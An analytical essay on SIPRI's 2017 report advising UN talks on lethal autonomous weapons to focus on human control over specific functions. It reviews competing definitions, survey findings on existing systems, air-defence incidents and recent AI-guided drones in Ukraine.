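# SIPRI's 2017 advice to base UN talks on autonomous weapons on human control rather than definitions

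## What were the UN talks stuck on when SIPRI published its report?

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) is the United Nations' label for weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, in a sense that is still disputed. States have discussed them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. In November 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control, published *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey of the technology with advice for those talks. In it, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) recommended that diplomats ask which tasks a weapon performs without a person, and how that changes human control over it, instead of arguing over autonomous weapons as a category.

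### The treaty and the positions in November 2017

The CCW bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. It consists of a short convention and a set of protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. States negotiate new protocols as new weapons require them. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can hold up a decision.

Autonomous weapons came onto the international agenda in the spring of 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on what he called lethal autonomous robots. The CCW held an informal meeting of experts in May 2014, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014) describes as the first multilateral meeting on the topic. Two more followed in 2015 and 2016. The parties then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body that could agree on recommendations. They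 also asked it to consider a working definition of LAWS, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) wrote for the delegates. The GGE opened its first meeting on 13 November 2017, after the convention's financial problems had shortened its programme for the year. SIPRI launched its report the same week.

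Nineteen states and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, most other states had said at earlier meetings that they were not ready to discuss a ban, because they were still working out what growing autonomy in weapons would mean.

Opinion at the talks may have moved further than that, at least by one campaigner's account. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a bulletin for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reported that a majority of states now favoured a legally binding instrument, and that at least 20 of them wanted a prohibition. Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a ban. France and Germany proposed a political declaration as a compromise, which the United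 States also declined to support.

Definitions came up in all of these discussions. Italy said everything else would depend on a definition. The British delegation thought it was too early for a ban because nobody had yet defined the weapons, while the Israeli delegation thought it was too early to define them. Because the talks worked by consensus, these two positions together could block both a definition and a ban, which Acheson called a catch-22. Egypt replied that states had banned blinding lasers without first agreeing on a definition. The following month, ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and security, reported that some states had come to see the insistence on a definition as a sort of filibuster.

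Every state taking part did agree, by Acheson's account, that people must keep some control over weapons and the use of force, though they differed on what kind of control and over which functions. The group put both the characteristics of the weapons and human–machine interaction on its list for 2018, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018).

### Three kinds of definition, tried on one weapon

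Some delegations probably were stalling, but the disagreement was also substantive. Boulanin (2016) observed in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a working paper that preceded the report, that some states defined autonomy broadly enough to include weapons already in service, while others defined it so narrowly that no existing weapon qualified. As a result, delegates who used the word "autonomy" were often talking about different weapons.

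Boulanin and Verbruggen sorted the competing definitions into three groups, a classification they admitted was "hardly ideal".

Some definitions are based on the human's place in the chain of command, usually described in relation to a "loop", the sequence of steps that ends in an attack. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody has any part in the attack after the weapon is activated. The report's main example of such a definition comes from the US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon's 2023 revision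 kept this definition, dropping only the word "human" before "operator".

Other definitions depend on how sophisticated the machine is. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) reserves the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which can choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. It calls a system "automated" if it responds to its sensors by following preset rules, because anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. The ministry published this doctrine three months before the GGE met and has since withdrawn it.

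The remaining definitions are based on the tasks a weapon performs. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", which are selecting a target (including searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it. Switzerland's working definition was broader and covered any weapon that can carry out tasks under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, "in partial or full replacement of a human in the use of force".

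These groups are not clearly separated. UNIDIR's primer, published the same month, grouped the American definition with the ICRC's as based on functions, whereas Boulanin and Verbruggen had put it under command. But the groups do differ on which actual weapons count as autonomous, as one example shows.

Take an aircraft that flies to an area, listens for radar signals and dives into any radar it detects. Nobody approves the individual strike.

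The American definition covers the aircraft because, after launch, it finds and attacks a target without needing an operator to step in. It would still be covered if a data link let someone watch and call off the dive, because the directive also counts human-supervised weapons as autonomous. The Swiss definition covers the aircraft too. So does the ICRC's, because the aircraft searches for, detects and attacks targets without human intervention.

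Under the British definition, the aircraft would be automated rather than autonomous, however long it flew alone. It compares incoming signals with a stored description of a radar and acts on a match, but it does not understand its commander's aim or why a particular radar matters.

On a plain reading, both the American and ICRC definitions cover the radar hunter, but the American one is slightly less certain to. Under the US directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. If the commander decides at launch that the target is every radar in a certain valley, one could argue that the commander has already done the selecting and the aircraft is just carrying out the order. UNIDIR raised this problem with a weapon that can recognize several kinds of target, and found that the directive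 did not settle it. UNIDIR worried that commanders would name whole areas, or classes as loose as "vehicles", as the target, so that a weapon labelled semi-autonomous would behave in use like an autonomous one. It found a similar ambiguity in the ICRC's word "select", although the ICRC's definition also explicitly mentions searching and detecting, which makes it harder to argue that the radar hunter is excluded.

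A treaty that prohibited only "autonomous weapons" would therefore ban this aircraft under the ICRC's definition but permit it under Britain's. Britain's definition would permit every existing weapon, because the Ministry of Defence held that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were unlikely to for many years, if ever. Britain gave up very little by promising never to develop them. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, made this complaint at the time in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, arguing that such a futuristic definition placed no limits on systems in which computers repeatedly choose targets.

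Smaller differences in wording could also change which weapons a definition covered. The Netherlands limited its definition to weapons whose attack nobody can stop after launch. The radar-hunting weapon would therefore fall outside it if a data link let an operator call off the attack, although the link made no difference under the US definition. France's definition required a total absence of human supervision and excluded all existing automatic systems.

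A broad definition does not have to lead to a broad ban. The ICRC offered its wording as a description and did not claim that every weapon it covered was unlawful. UNIDIR advised states to define the whole category broadly, then identify the troubling applications within it, and then decide what to do about them. This is sensible, and it answers much of the objection that the ICRC's definition covers too much. It also requires a good deal of trust. UNIDIR noticed that some states seemed reluctant to accept a broad category, perhaps for fear of casting doubt on weapons they already had or would soon have. It expected both supporters and opponents to push for the definition that served their aims. Even within one country's policy debate, the definition remains disputed. Tan (2026) wrote in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that no one could agree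 on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### The ideas the report inherited

The main parts of the alternative that Boulanin and Verbruggen proposed to the diplomats had already been circulating for three or four years.

"Meaningful human control" came into the debate from Article 36. In March 2013 a British defence minister had told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. A Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011, however, called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors, and judged that this could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) seized on the gap between the two. Somebody always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, the group argued, so a bare promise of human control rules out almost nothing. It asked for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, and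 listed minimum requirements:

- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason why a specific object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the attack.
- A human operator must start the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The radar hunter shows why the qualification about individual attacks matters. Launching it is a positive action, and the commander who orders the launch can be held responsible for it. But at launch the commander may not know which radar the aircraft will find, or what is next to it. Whether the control is meaningful then depends on the size of the area, the length of the flight and how much the commander knows about the place. None of the definitions above includes these factors.

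In November 2013, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked what constitutes human control and when it ceases to be meaningful. By the following year, the phrase "meaningful human control" had spread far enough for UNIDIR to devote a paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), to its strengths and weaknesses. By late 2017 many states had endorsed the phrase without agreeing on a definition. The Netherlands was content with control in the "wider loop" of planning and programming, whereas Brazil insisted that legality depended on control in the inner loop. The United States preferred its directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and denied that any fixed minimum could suit every weapon. Shifting the talks to human control would still leave states arguing about what the terms meant.

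The term "critical functions" goes back at least to an ICRC expert meeting in March 2014, where it referred to acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A later ICRC meeting of 20 states and 14 individual experts aimed, among other things, to understand autonomy in the critical functions of existing weapons. SIPRI went on to study much the same question on a larger scale.

The clearest early statement of the task-based view is UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), which Boulanin and Verbruggen cite. UNIDIR argued that autonomy is a characteristic of particular functions, not an object in itself. A weapon may navigate on its own but leave the choice of target to a person, so a diplomat learns very little from hearing the whole weapon called autonomous. Context also matters. Since 1980, ships have carried the Phalanx,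 a gun that shoots down incoming missiles with little or no real-time human control. UNIDIR thought it had caused so little controversy because it is defensive, fires at objects rather than people, and works in uncluttered surroundings. The same degree of autonomy would be much more controversial in a city full of civilians.

UNIDIR therefore advised states to first identify the functions that worried them and the conditions that made those functions more or less worrying, and to leave definitions for later, if they needed them at all. It warned that an early definition based on technical features would be easy to get around.

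SIPRI took up this approach in a project it began in February 2016 under Vincent Boulanin, a political scientist. Maaike Verbruggen joined as a research assistant that April and left for doctoral research in Brussels the month the report appeared. Boulanin had planned four working papers leading to a final report in early 2017. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, a network of research institutes, lists two of them from December 2016, a primer on autonomy and a study of where the innovation comes from. The primer already contains, in nearly the same words, the report's case for judging autonomy function by function.

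The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded the work. The Dutch and Swiss governments had also funded UNIDIR's 2014 project. Acheson did not list any of the four among the states that called for a prohibition that week, and an approach that put off the question of a ban suited them well enough. The report states that its views are the authors' alone, and the task-based argument should be judged on its merits regardless of who funded it. Compared with the primer, the longer report mainly added evidence, above all a dataset of 381 military systems.

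## What did the survey find about the human role in existing weapons?

Boulanin and Verbruggen looked for military systems that could do at least part of their work alone, whether moving, finding or attacking targets, processing intelligence, cooperating with other machines or monitoring their own faults. By April 2017 they had found 381. Of these, 175 carried weapons and 195 did not, and the researchers could not tell whether the other 11 did. The systems were in use or under development in twelve countries that SIPRI ranks among the largest arms producers: the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, France, Italy, Japan, Israel, South Korea, Germany, India, Sweden and China.

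All the information came from interviews and open sources, which ranged from industry guides and scientific articles to company press releases and YouTube videos. The researchers tried to find at least three independent sources on each system. They had trouble finding or verifying details for many systems, so they used a colour code to grade the information's reliability.

The survey is a useful catalogue of examples but a poor basis for percentages. The researchers included only systems with some autonomy, so the figures cannot show how common autonomy is among weapons in general. Each model counts once, whether armies have bought hundreds or none. The researchers also left out guided munitions, such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, because cataloguing them would have required a separate study.

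### What the targeting systems leave to people

Boulanin and Verbruggen found that movement was the most common autonomous function, present in 277 systems. Targeting came second, with 154 systems whose software handled at least one step, such as detecting or tracking a target.

| What the targeting software does | Systems |
|---|---|
| Advises a person, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Can attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
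| Advises a person, but may also be able to attack alone | 31 |
| Finds targets for other forces (23 unarmed systems, one of unclear status) | 24 |

On these numbers, somewhere between 49 and 80 of the 130 armed systems could attack without anyone approving the target. The authors attached a footnote to the 49, explaining that open sources did not reveal whether the software was connected to an automatic firing mechanism. If that were true of the 49, they could not have said that those systems can attack by themselves. The footnote seems to describe the 31, mostly air defence systems, about which the authors express the same doubt in the main text. The figure of 49 is therefore probably sound, but if the footnote does apply to it, the survey provides no firm number.

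These 49 weapons were not necessarily all in service. The dataset includes 17 active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at an armoured vehicle. Their makers designed all 17 to do this entirely without a person, but armed forces were using only seven.

Most of the 49 systems protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. People generally supervise them, and use the automatic mode only when an attack would be too fast for a person to respond. Crews can switch an active protection system off, but they have no time to judge each target. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away.

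The software was fairly crude. Since the 1970s, automatic target recognition has worked by comparing what a sensor picks up with a stored signature, such as the height and shape of a tank, the sound of a submarine or the speed of a missile. Bad weather and cluttered backgrounds caused many more false detections. The software could not tell whether civilians were near the target and, with one reported exception, could not recognize a surrender. Much of the human role therefore came before the attack, when people had to make those judgements in choosing the type of target and the place and time to use the weapon.

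### A ship's gun, a sentry gun and a radar hunter

The Phalanx, the ship defence gun that UNIDIR had used as an example of uncontroversial autonomy, picks its targets by a few simple rules. When its radar detects an object, its computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and whether its speed is between two preset limits, which the crew can adjust. The gun engages only objects that meet all three conditions.

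These rules don't identify the object. Larger air defence systems often send out an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but guns like the Phalanx usually lack this feature. A friendly aircraft flying at the ship at the wrong speed would qualify as a target under the rules alone. The crew's control consists of deciding when it is safe to turn the gun on and stopping it if something goes wrong. They need to be quick, because many short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems.

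The Super aEgis II is a South Korean gun turret that uses cameras and heat sensors to detect people up to three kilometres away in daylight. It cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, originally designed it to do everything by itself, including issuing a spoken warning and then shooting. Prospective buyers reportedly worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM gave it three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the first mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire.

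DODAAM says all its customers have chosen the first mode. This is encouraging, because it suggests that armed forces did not trust a machine to shoot people unsupervised. But the claim comes from the manufacturer, by way of a BBC article that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, and the customers' guns still have the other two modes.

A loitering weapon waits over an area for a target and then dives into it, so the human decision may come hours before the attack. Operators control most of these weapons remotely. The dataset contained only four operational models that could find, track and attack targets alone after launch, all of them Israeli: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K. The Harpy's only mode is that of the radar-hunting aircraft described earlier. The Harpy NG can stay in the air for nine hours. Before launch, people set the area and the kinds of target, and may also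 rank the targets so that the weapon moves on to secondary ones if it does not find the preferred ones.

The three newer models also have a mode that keeps an operator involved, and their fully autonomous mode seems to be reserved for attacks on air defences. Boulanin and Verbruggen call the mode with an operator "human-in-the-loop", but they describe an operator who watches the attack and can abort it until a few seconds before impact. That is usually called "human-on-the-loop", unless the operator also has to approve the target, which Boulanin and Verbruggen do not specify. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop in this mode in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, when it hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers.

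Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all began developing loitering weapons that could attack autonomously, then cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because autonomous targeting was controversial. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. Bode and Watts (2023) noted in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that it remains unclear whether any armed force has used loitering weapons of this kind, including the Harpy, in an autonomous mode.

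### The missile outside the dataset

Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that loitering weapons were the only "offensive" type known to be able to find and attack targets autonomously, but their account of the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile, contradicts this.

Most guided missiles use autonomy only to reach a specific target that an operator has assigned. An operator can instead give the Brimstone an area to search, but must first assess whether friendly forces or civilians might be there. After launch, the missile uses radar to look for armoured vehicles, and it can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings. Several missiles fired together can coordinate so that they do not all hit the same vehicle. An operator can optionally guide the missile with a laser, but Boulanin and Verbruggen state that it has no human-in-the-loop mode. They also describe it as operational and say it works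 very much like a loitering weapon.

They probably overlooked the conflict because they had excluded guided munitions from the dataset. They also questioned whether these munitions count as autonomous weapons, since a person usually assigns the target in advance. That reason does not apply to the Brimstone, which selects its own targets within the area. Their technical evidence on the missile is thin and comes partly from a defence website and a trade site. But if their description is right, the finding that autonomous attack was mostly defensive depends partly on which weapons they counted. The dataset may well understate how far armed forces had already accepted a human role that ends at launch.

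### When the person is the one who fails

Keeping a person in charge does not guarantee a good decision. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on the plane. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly detected that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a combat aircraft descending towards them.

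Bode and Watts give a fuller account, in which Aegis contributed to the mistake. The system had automatically changed the number that identified the airliner on the crew's displays, and the old number now belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change, which probably explains why his crew told him that the airliner was losing height. He decided to fire four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis system, and its captain decided that the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane.

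The Vincennes incident gives only limited support to the argument for more automation. The computer had the altitude right and the crew had it wrong, but Aegis could not determine what type of aircraft it was tracking. Pentagon investigators found that the system had performed as designed and that identifying the aircraft required human judgement.

In Iraq in 2003, crews of the Patriot air defence system made the opposite mistake and trusted their computers too much. The Patriot shot down a British Tornado on 24 March and an American F-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Its software had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, using criteria that covered many such missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado also did not answer the electronic query that would have identified it as friendly. The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the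 Patriot's engagements in that operation.

The US Army already knew that the classification software and the identification system were unreliable, but it had such confidence in the automatic mode that it had cut the crews' training and experience. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision on the Tornado. The crew had about a minute, much longer than the few seconds often available in air defence. Shortage of time was only part of the problem, because the crew also lacked the knowledge to question what the screen showed them.

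In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley draws on decades of work with these systems as a US Army engineering psychologist. He led the Army's efforts to improve the vigilance of Patriot operators after the 2003 shootings. Bode and Watts report that Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect someone to supervise a complex automated system reliably when they have little to do while it works normally. The job is dull for long periods and then suddenly requires an expert. Hawley thinks the Army could meet its own requirement for human control with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

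Bode and Watts conclude that human control over air defence has become meaningless in some situations. They argue that operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the surroundings, and be able to question the machine's decision. They think better training is necessary but not enough. They selected cases in which something had gone badly wrong, so the study cannot show how often supervision succeeds or whether the same crews would have done better with simpler equipment. It does show that a weapon can meet a formal requirement for human approval even when the person approving has little basis for the decision.

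In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighters in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The two airmen in the destroyed jet ejected. The ship had the latest version of the Aegis combat system, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), a public radio reporting project. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation, which found that the crew wrongly believed that the data link and the system for identifying friendly aircraft were working. Both had been failing for weeks. The captain had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. The officer on watch at the strike group did not order a ceasefire in the nearly five minutes after the first report of the shooting.

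### What has changed in the weapons

Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that machine learning for target recognition was still experimental. Developers lacked suitable training data, some of which was classified, and could not reliably predict how a trained system would respond to unfamiliar input. In one civilian experiment, an invisible change to a picture caused software to label a lion as a library. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought armed forces were unlikely to field weapons with machine learning soon unless engineers found better ways to verify them.

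This finding is out of date. In their 2023 study of 24 loitering weapons, Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence in only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that a growing number of drones, loitering weapons, air defences and ground vehicles now use computer vision. But it gives reasons to doubt the claim that the Kargu-2 has attacked people on its own. A UN panel of experts could not support that claim with evidence, and the manufacturer maintains that an operator has to approve each attack.

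By 2026, the war in Ukraine had led armies to buy AI guidance in quantity. Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology cluster, tested systems from seven manufacturers against moving ground targets. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to the target from more than 500 metres away and complete the attack without further help from the pilot. Six passed and were recommended for purchase, according to a Czech news report, První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026). Brave1 also reported that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year.

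The defensive weapons in SIPRI's dataset attack by themselves mainly because people are too slow. Attack drones are automated for a different reason. A drone may have a capable pilot, but jamming can cut the connection just before impact, and onboard software can then finish the attack. The jamming can also prevent the person in charge from calling off the attack. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian article, discusses how AI guidance may make jamming less effective and whether decoys can fool the guidance.

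In the Ukrainian systems, the operator still decides whether to activate the autonomous mode. The Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in September, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), that the technology could not yet replace the operator completely. Russia may have gone further. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that Ukrainian investigators had examined the remains of this drone and others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. The claim comes from one side in the war, but if it is correct, software in that drone made the choice that Ukraine says it still leaves to its pilots.

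## What did the report recommend, and does its argument hold?

Boulanin and Verbruggen ended their survey with eight recommendations for the GGE. The first two contain the argument for changing the subject of the talks, and the other six mostly concern what diplomats should study and whom they should consult.

### Why one label for a whole weapon misleads

The argument starts from Boulanin and Verbruggen's definition of autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its environment. The word "task" is important because a weapon may navigate, search, identify a target, fire and check itself for faults, and may need a person for only some of these tasks.

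The human role can also change during a mission. An operator might steer a loitering weapon to an area, let it search on its own, and then take back control to decide whether to attack. With the Super aEgis II gun turret, the human role depends on which mode is in use.

A single label for the whole weapon leaves out these differences, as UNIDIR had already pointed out. It also lumps together tasks that raise very different concerns, such as a drone flying itself home, which hardly anyone objects to, and a drone choosing whom to kill, which many people object to. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought the concept of LAWS kept diplomats arguing about the level at which a whole system becomes autonomous. They advised the GGE to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead, one function at a time, and expected states to agree more easily on that basis.

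The premises are sound, but the conclusion goes slightly too far. Boulanin and Verbruggen called autonomy as a general attribute of a weapon "imprecise, if not meaningless". It is certainly imprecise, but one can still classify a weapon by the most it can do alone, as the American and ICRC definitions do. The SIPRI researchers did much the same when they counted 49 systems that could attack without a person's direct involvement. Such a label is useful for describing what a weapon can do, though it is a poor guide to whether a particular use would be acceptable.

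### Why "full" autonomy was the wrong target

In their second recommendation, Boulanin and Verbruggen urged diplomats to stop concentrating on fully autonomous weapons. They argued that armed forces were not planning to remove people altogether, and that a debate about weapons without people would miss the problems that more limited autonomy was already causing. They also argued that no weapon will ever be fully autonomous, because people will always write its program and limit its freedom of action at some level.

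The claim about military plans relied heavily on evidence from one country. The US Department of Defense said it wanted autonomy to complement human decisions, but Boulanin and Verbruggen acknowledged that no other armed force had set out a clear policy. The point about neglected problems has held up better. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) also concluded in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a focus on futuristic machines distracts states from the legal and ethical problems of existing ones.

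Boulanin and Verbruggen wanted the GGE to ask how autonomy changes the nature, location and timing of human decisions, and what control people should keep. For example, a pilot who bombs a radar station chooses a particular radar, near the target and shortly before the attack. When a crew launches a Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting weapon, they choose only a type of radar and an area to search, and they do so at the launch site, perhaps hours before the attack. People debating whether the Harpy is "fully" autonomous could easily overlook these differences in what humans decide, where and when.

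### The other six recommendations

The remaining advice, in the original numbering, was to:

3. look beyond targeting, at weapons that cooperate in swarms and at software that processes intelligence;
4. clarify what machine learning can do, how systems that keep learning in use differ from those that do not, and what deep learning in target recognition would mean for the legal review of new weapons;
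5. test legal and ethical arguments on case studies of real and planned weapons;
6. learn from the aerospace, car and robotics industries, which were already working on definitions of autonomy, human control and safety testing;
7. avoid hampering civilian research, by aiming any controls at the late stage of development, when a technology becomes a weapon;
8. look for ways to stop terrorists and criminals from turning civilian technology into weapons, such as export controls or built-in safeguards.

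The third recommendation is easy to overlook because others who favour the functional approach have concentrated on the critical functions. After the GGE's first meeting, *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), advised states to concentrate on those functions. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, cites SIPRI's report for the functional view, then focuses on selecting and engaging targets, because most of the effects under discussion come from handing those two functions to machines.

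Boulanin and Verbruggen did not want to confine the talks in this way. They pointed out that navigation and swarming can make a weapon much more powerful even if a person chooses the targets, and that nobody had settled what human control over a large swarm would involve. Software that helps a drone navigate by camera may also help engineers build better target recognition. These are good reasons to keep watching the other functions. But a wider agenda also gave the group, which was slow and decided by consensus, more to disagree about.

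Boulanin and Verbruggen defined autonomy, and their glossary defines critical functions in nearly the ICRC's words. They rejected only the dispute over when a whole system counts as autonomous, though they were not entirely consistent about it. Their glossary defines an autonomous system partly by its understanding of the world and its ability to choose between courses of action, which is close to the British approach they had found hard to apply in practice. They also cited the car industry's scale for self-driving systems, which runs from complete driver control to full autonomy, as an example of civilian expertise.

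### One weapon on two flights

For the case studies, Boulanin and Verbruggen suggested swarms of small drones, which were still experimental, and loitering weapons, which were already in use. They thought most states and campaigners would see no problem with how armed forces were then using existing weapons. They wanted diplomats to explain why, and then to say where and when the same weapons would become a problem. For loitering weapons they named three variables: the area, the loitering time, and the relationship between the person and the weapon while it loiters.

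The report left the exercise to the diplomats. The comparison below uses two hypothetical flights by the radar-hunting aircraft from the discussion of definitions.

| Variable | First flight | Second flight |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Empty sea | An inhabited town |
| Loitering time | Ten minutes | Six hours |
| Human role | An operator watches and can call off the dive | No link after launch |

Before the first flight, the commander can check that no civilian ships are nearby, and not much can change in ten minutes. If a ferry appears, the operator can stop the attack.

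Before the second flight, the commander may know that the enemy has radars in the town but not which one the aircraft will find. Three hours into the flight, enemy soldiers could park a mobile radar next to a block of flats. IHL requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The aircraft cannot make that judgement, and nobody can contact it to do so on its behalf. The flight might still be lawful, for example if everyone had left the town, but the risk of an unlawful attack is much higher.

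The aircraft, its software and its label under the American and British definitions are the same on both flights. The Dutch definition would label the flights differently, but only because the first has a data link and the second does not. Adding a link to the second flight would therefore change its label, even if the operator could see only a radar signal and did not know the flats were there.

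The variables also affect one another, which is hard to capture in a label for the aircraft. A communications link is more useful if it carries pictures, and six hours over remote ocean may be less dangerous than ten minutes over a busy market.

Sauer draws a similar contrast between a frigate at sea and a tank in a city. The frigate can remain under human control while its defences fire by themselves, if they fire only at incoming missiles and the crew uses that mode briefly. The tank's AI-assisted gun would need a person who understands the situation to trigger every shell.

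People who reason this way can still reach different answers. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, also want the rules to depend on a weapon's mission, location and manner of operating. But they consider loitering a reason for closer control, because it can make a weapon less predictable. They also hold that an attack with no human involvement after activation is incompatible with meaningful human control, which would rule out an unsupervised radar-hunting weapon even over empty sea. Case studies may therefore help diplomats pinpoint their disagreements without resolving them.

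### Can states regulate what they have not defined?

A treaty has to state what it applies to. Taddeo and Blanchard compared 12 official definitions and concluded that without a shared understanding of autonomous weapons, states would struggle to identify which weapons to ban, let alone enforce a ban. DIIS also thought the failure to agree on a basic definition harmed every state, although it saw the functional approach as the solution.

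Sauer, by contrast, thinks the attempt to define LAWS was misconceived from the start. Older arms control agreements counted objects such as missiles and tanks, but almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside how much it depends on a person. He therefore proposes requiring meaningful human control over the use of force instead of listing criteria that separate LAWS from other weapons.

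Sauer is right that a list of forbidden hardware would work badly, but a duty of human control also needs a scope, since states have to know which acts it covers. He provides most of that scope himself by singling out the selection and engagement of targets.

The two positions are largely compatible. Taddeo and Blanchard propose a broad definition that covers machines able to identify, select or attack a target without another agent's intervention, and they deliberately leave human control out of it. They argue that an automated weapon that needs no human intervention can still be under human control, and that many of the problems with these weapons concern how much control is desirable. A treaty could use a definition like theirs to say what it covers, and rules on human control to say what it permits. SIPRI's advice leaves room for this, because Boulanin and Verbruggen were proposing a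 subject for discussion, not drafting a treaty. But if states put off the question of scope for too long, they may agree on principles without knowing which weapons they cover.

### Air defences that most states accept

If the scope of the talks depends on tasks, it includes the Phalanx and similar guns. Sauer recalls that early in the talks several governments tried to keep such systems out of the debate by classifying them as "automatic". Norway's 2017 description of fully autonomous weapons, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, excludes highly automatic weapons already in use if they operate within tight limits of space and time.

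Sauer replies that engineers recognize no clear boundary between automatic and autonomous machines, and that machines should be judged by their targets instead. A machine that destroys only incoming munitions protects soldiers and raises no humanitarian concern. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose the targets by default, but would let states negotiate exceptions. With such exceptions, the Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS could fire on their own while supervised by someone able to stop them.

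Either reply meets the objection, because a treaty can cover a weapon without prohibiting it. But an exemption for all air defence would be too broad. The Patriot and Aegis systems have been involved in shooting down aircraft with people on board, despite human supervision. Sauer accepts that a ship under massive missile attack might rely on autonomous fire even at some risk to pilots, but only as a desperate act of self-defence. A safer exemption would specify the targets, the surroundings and how long the weapon may operate, which again means looking at how people use it.

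### Is "human control" any clearer than "autonomy"?

Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, wrote of meaningful human control that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". She argued that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore how armed forces operate, and that this one is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. *What is meaningful human control anyway*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, questions whether the standard adds anything to existing law. One proposed element is that combatants must have enough information about the target, the place and the weapon's effects, which the law of armed conflict already requires.

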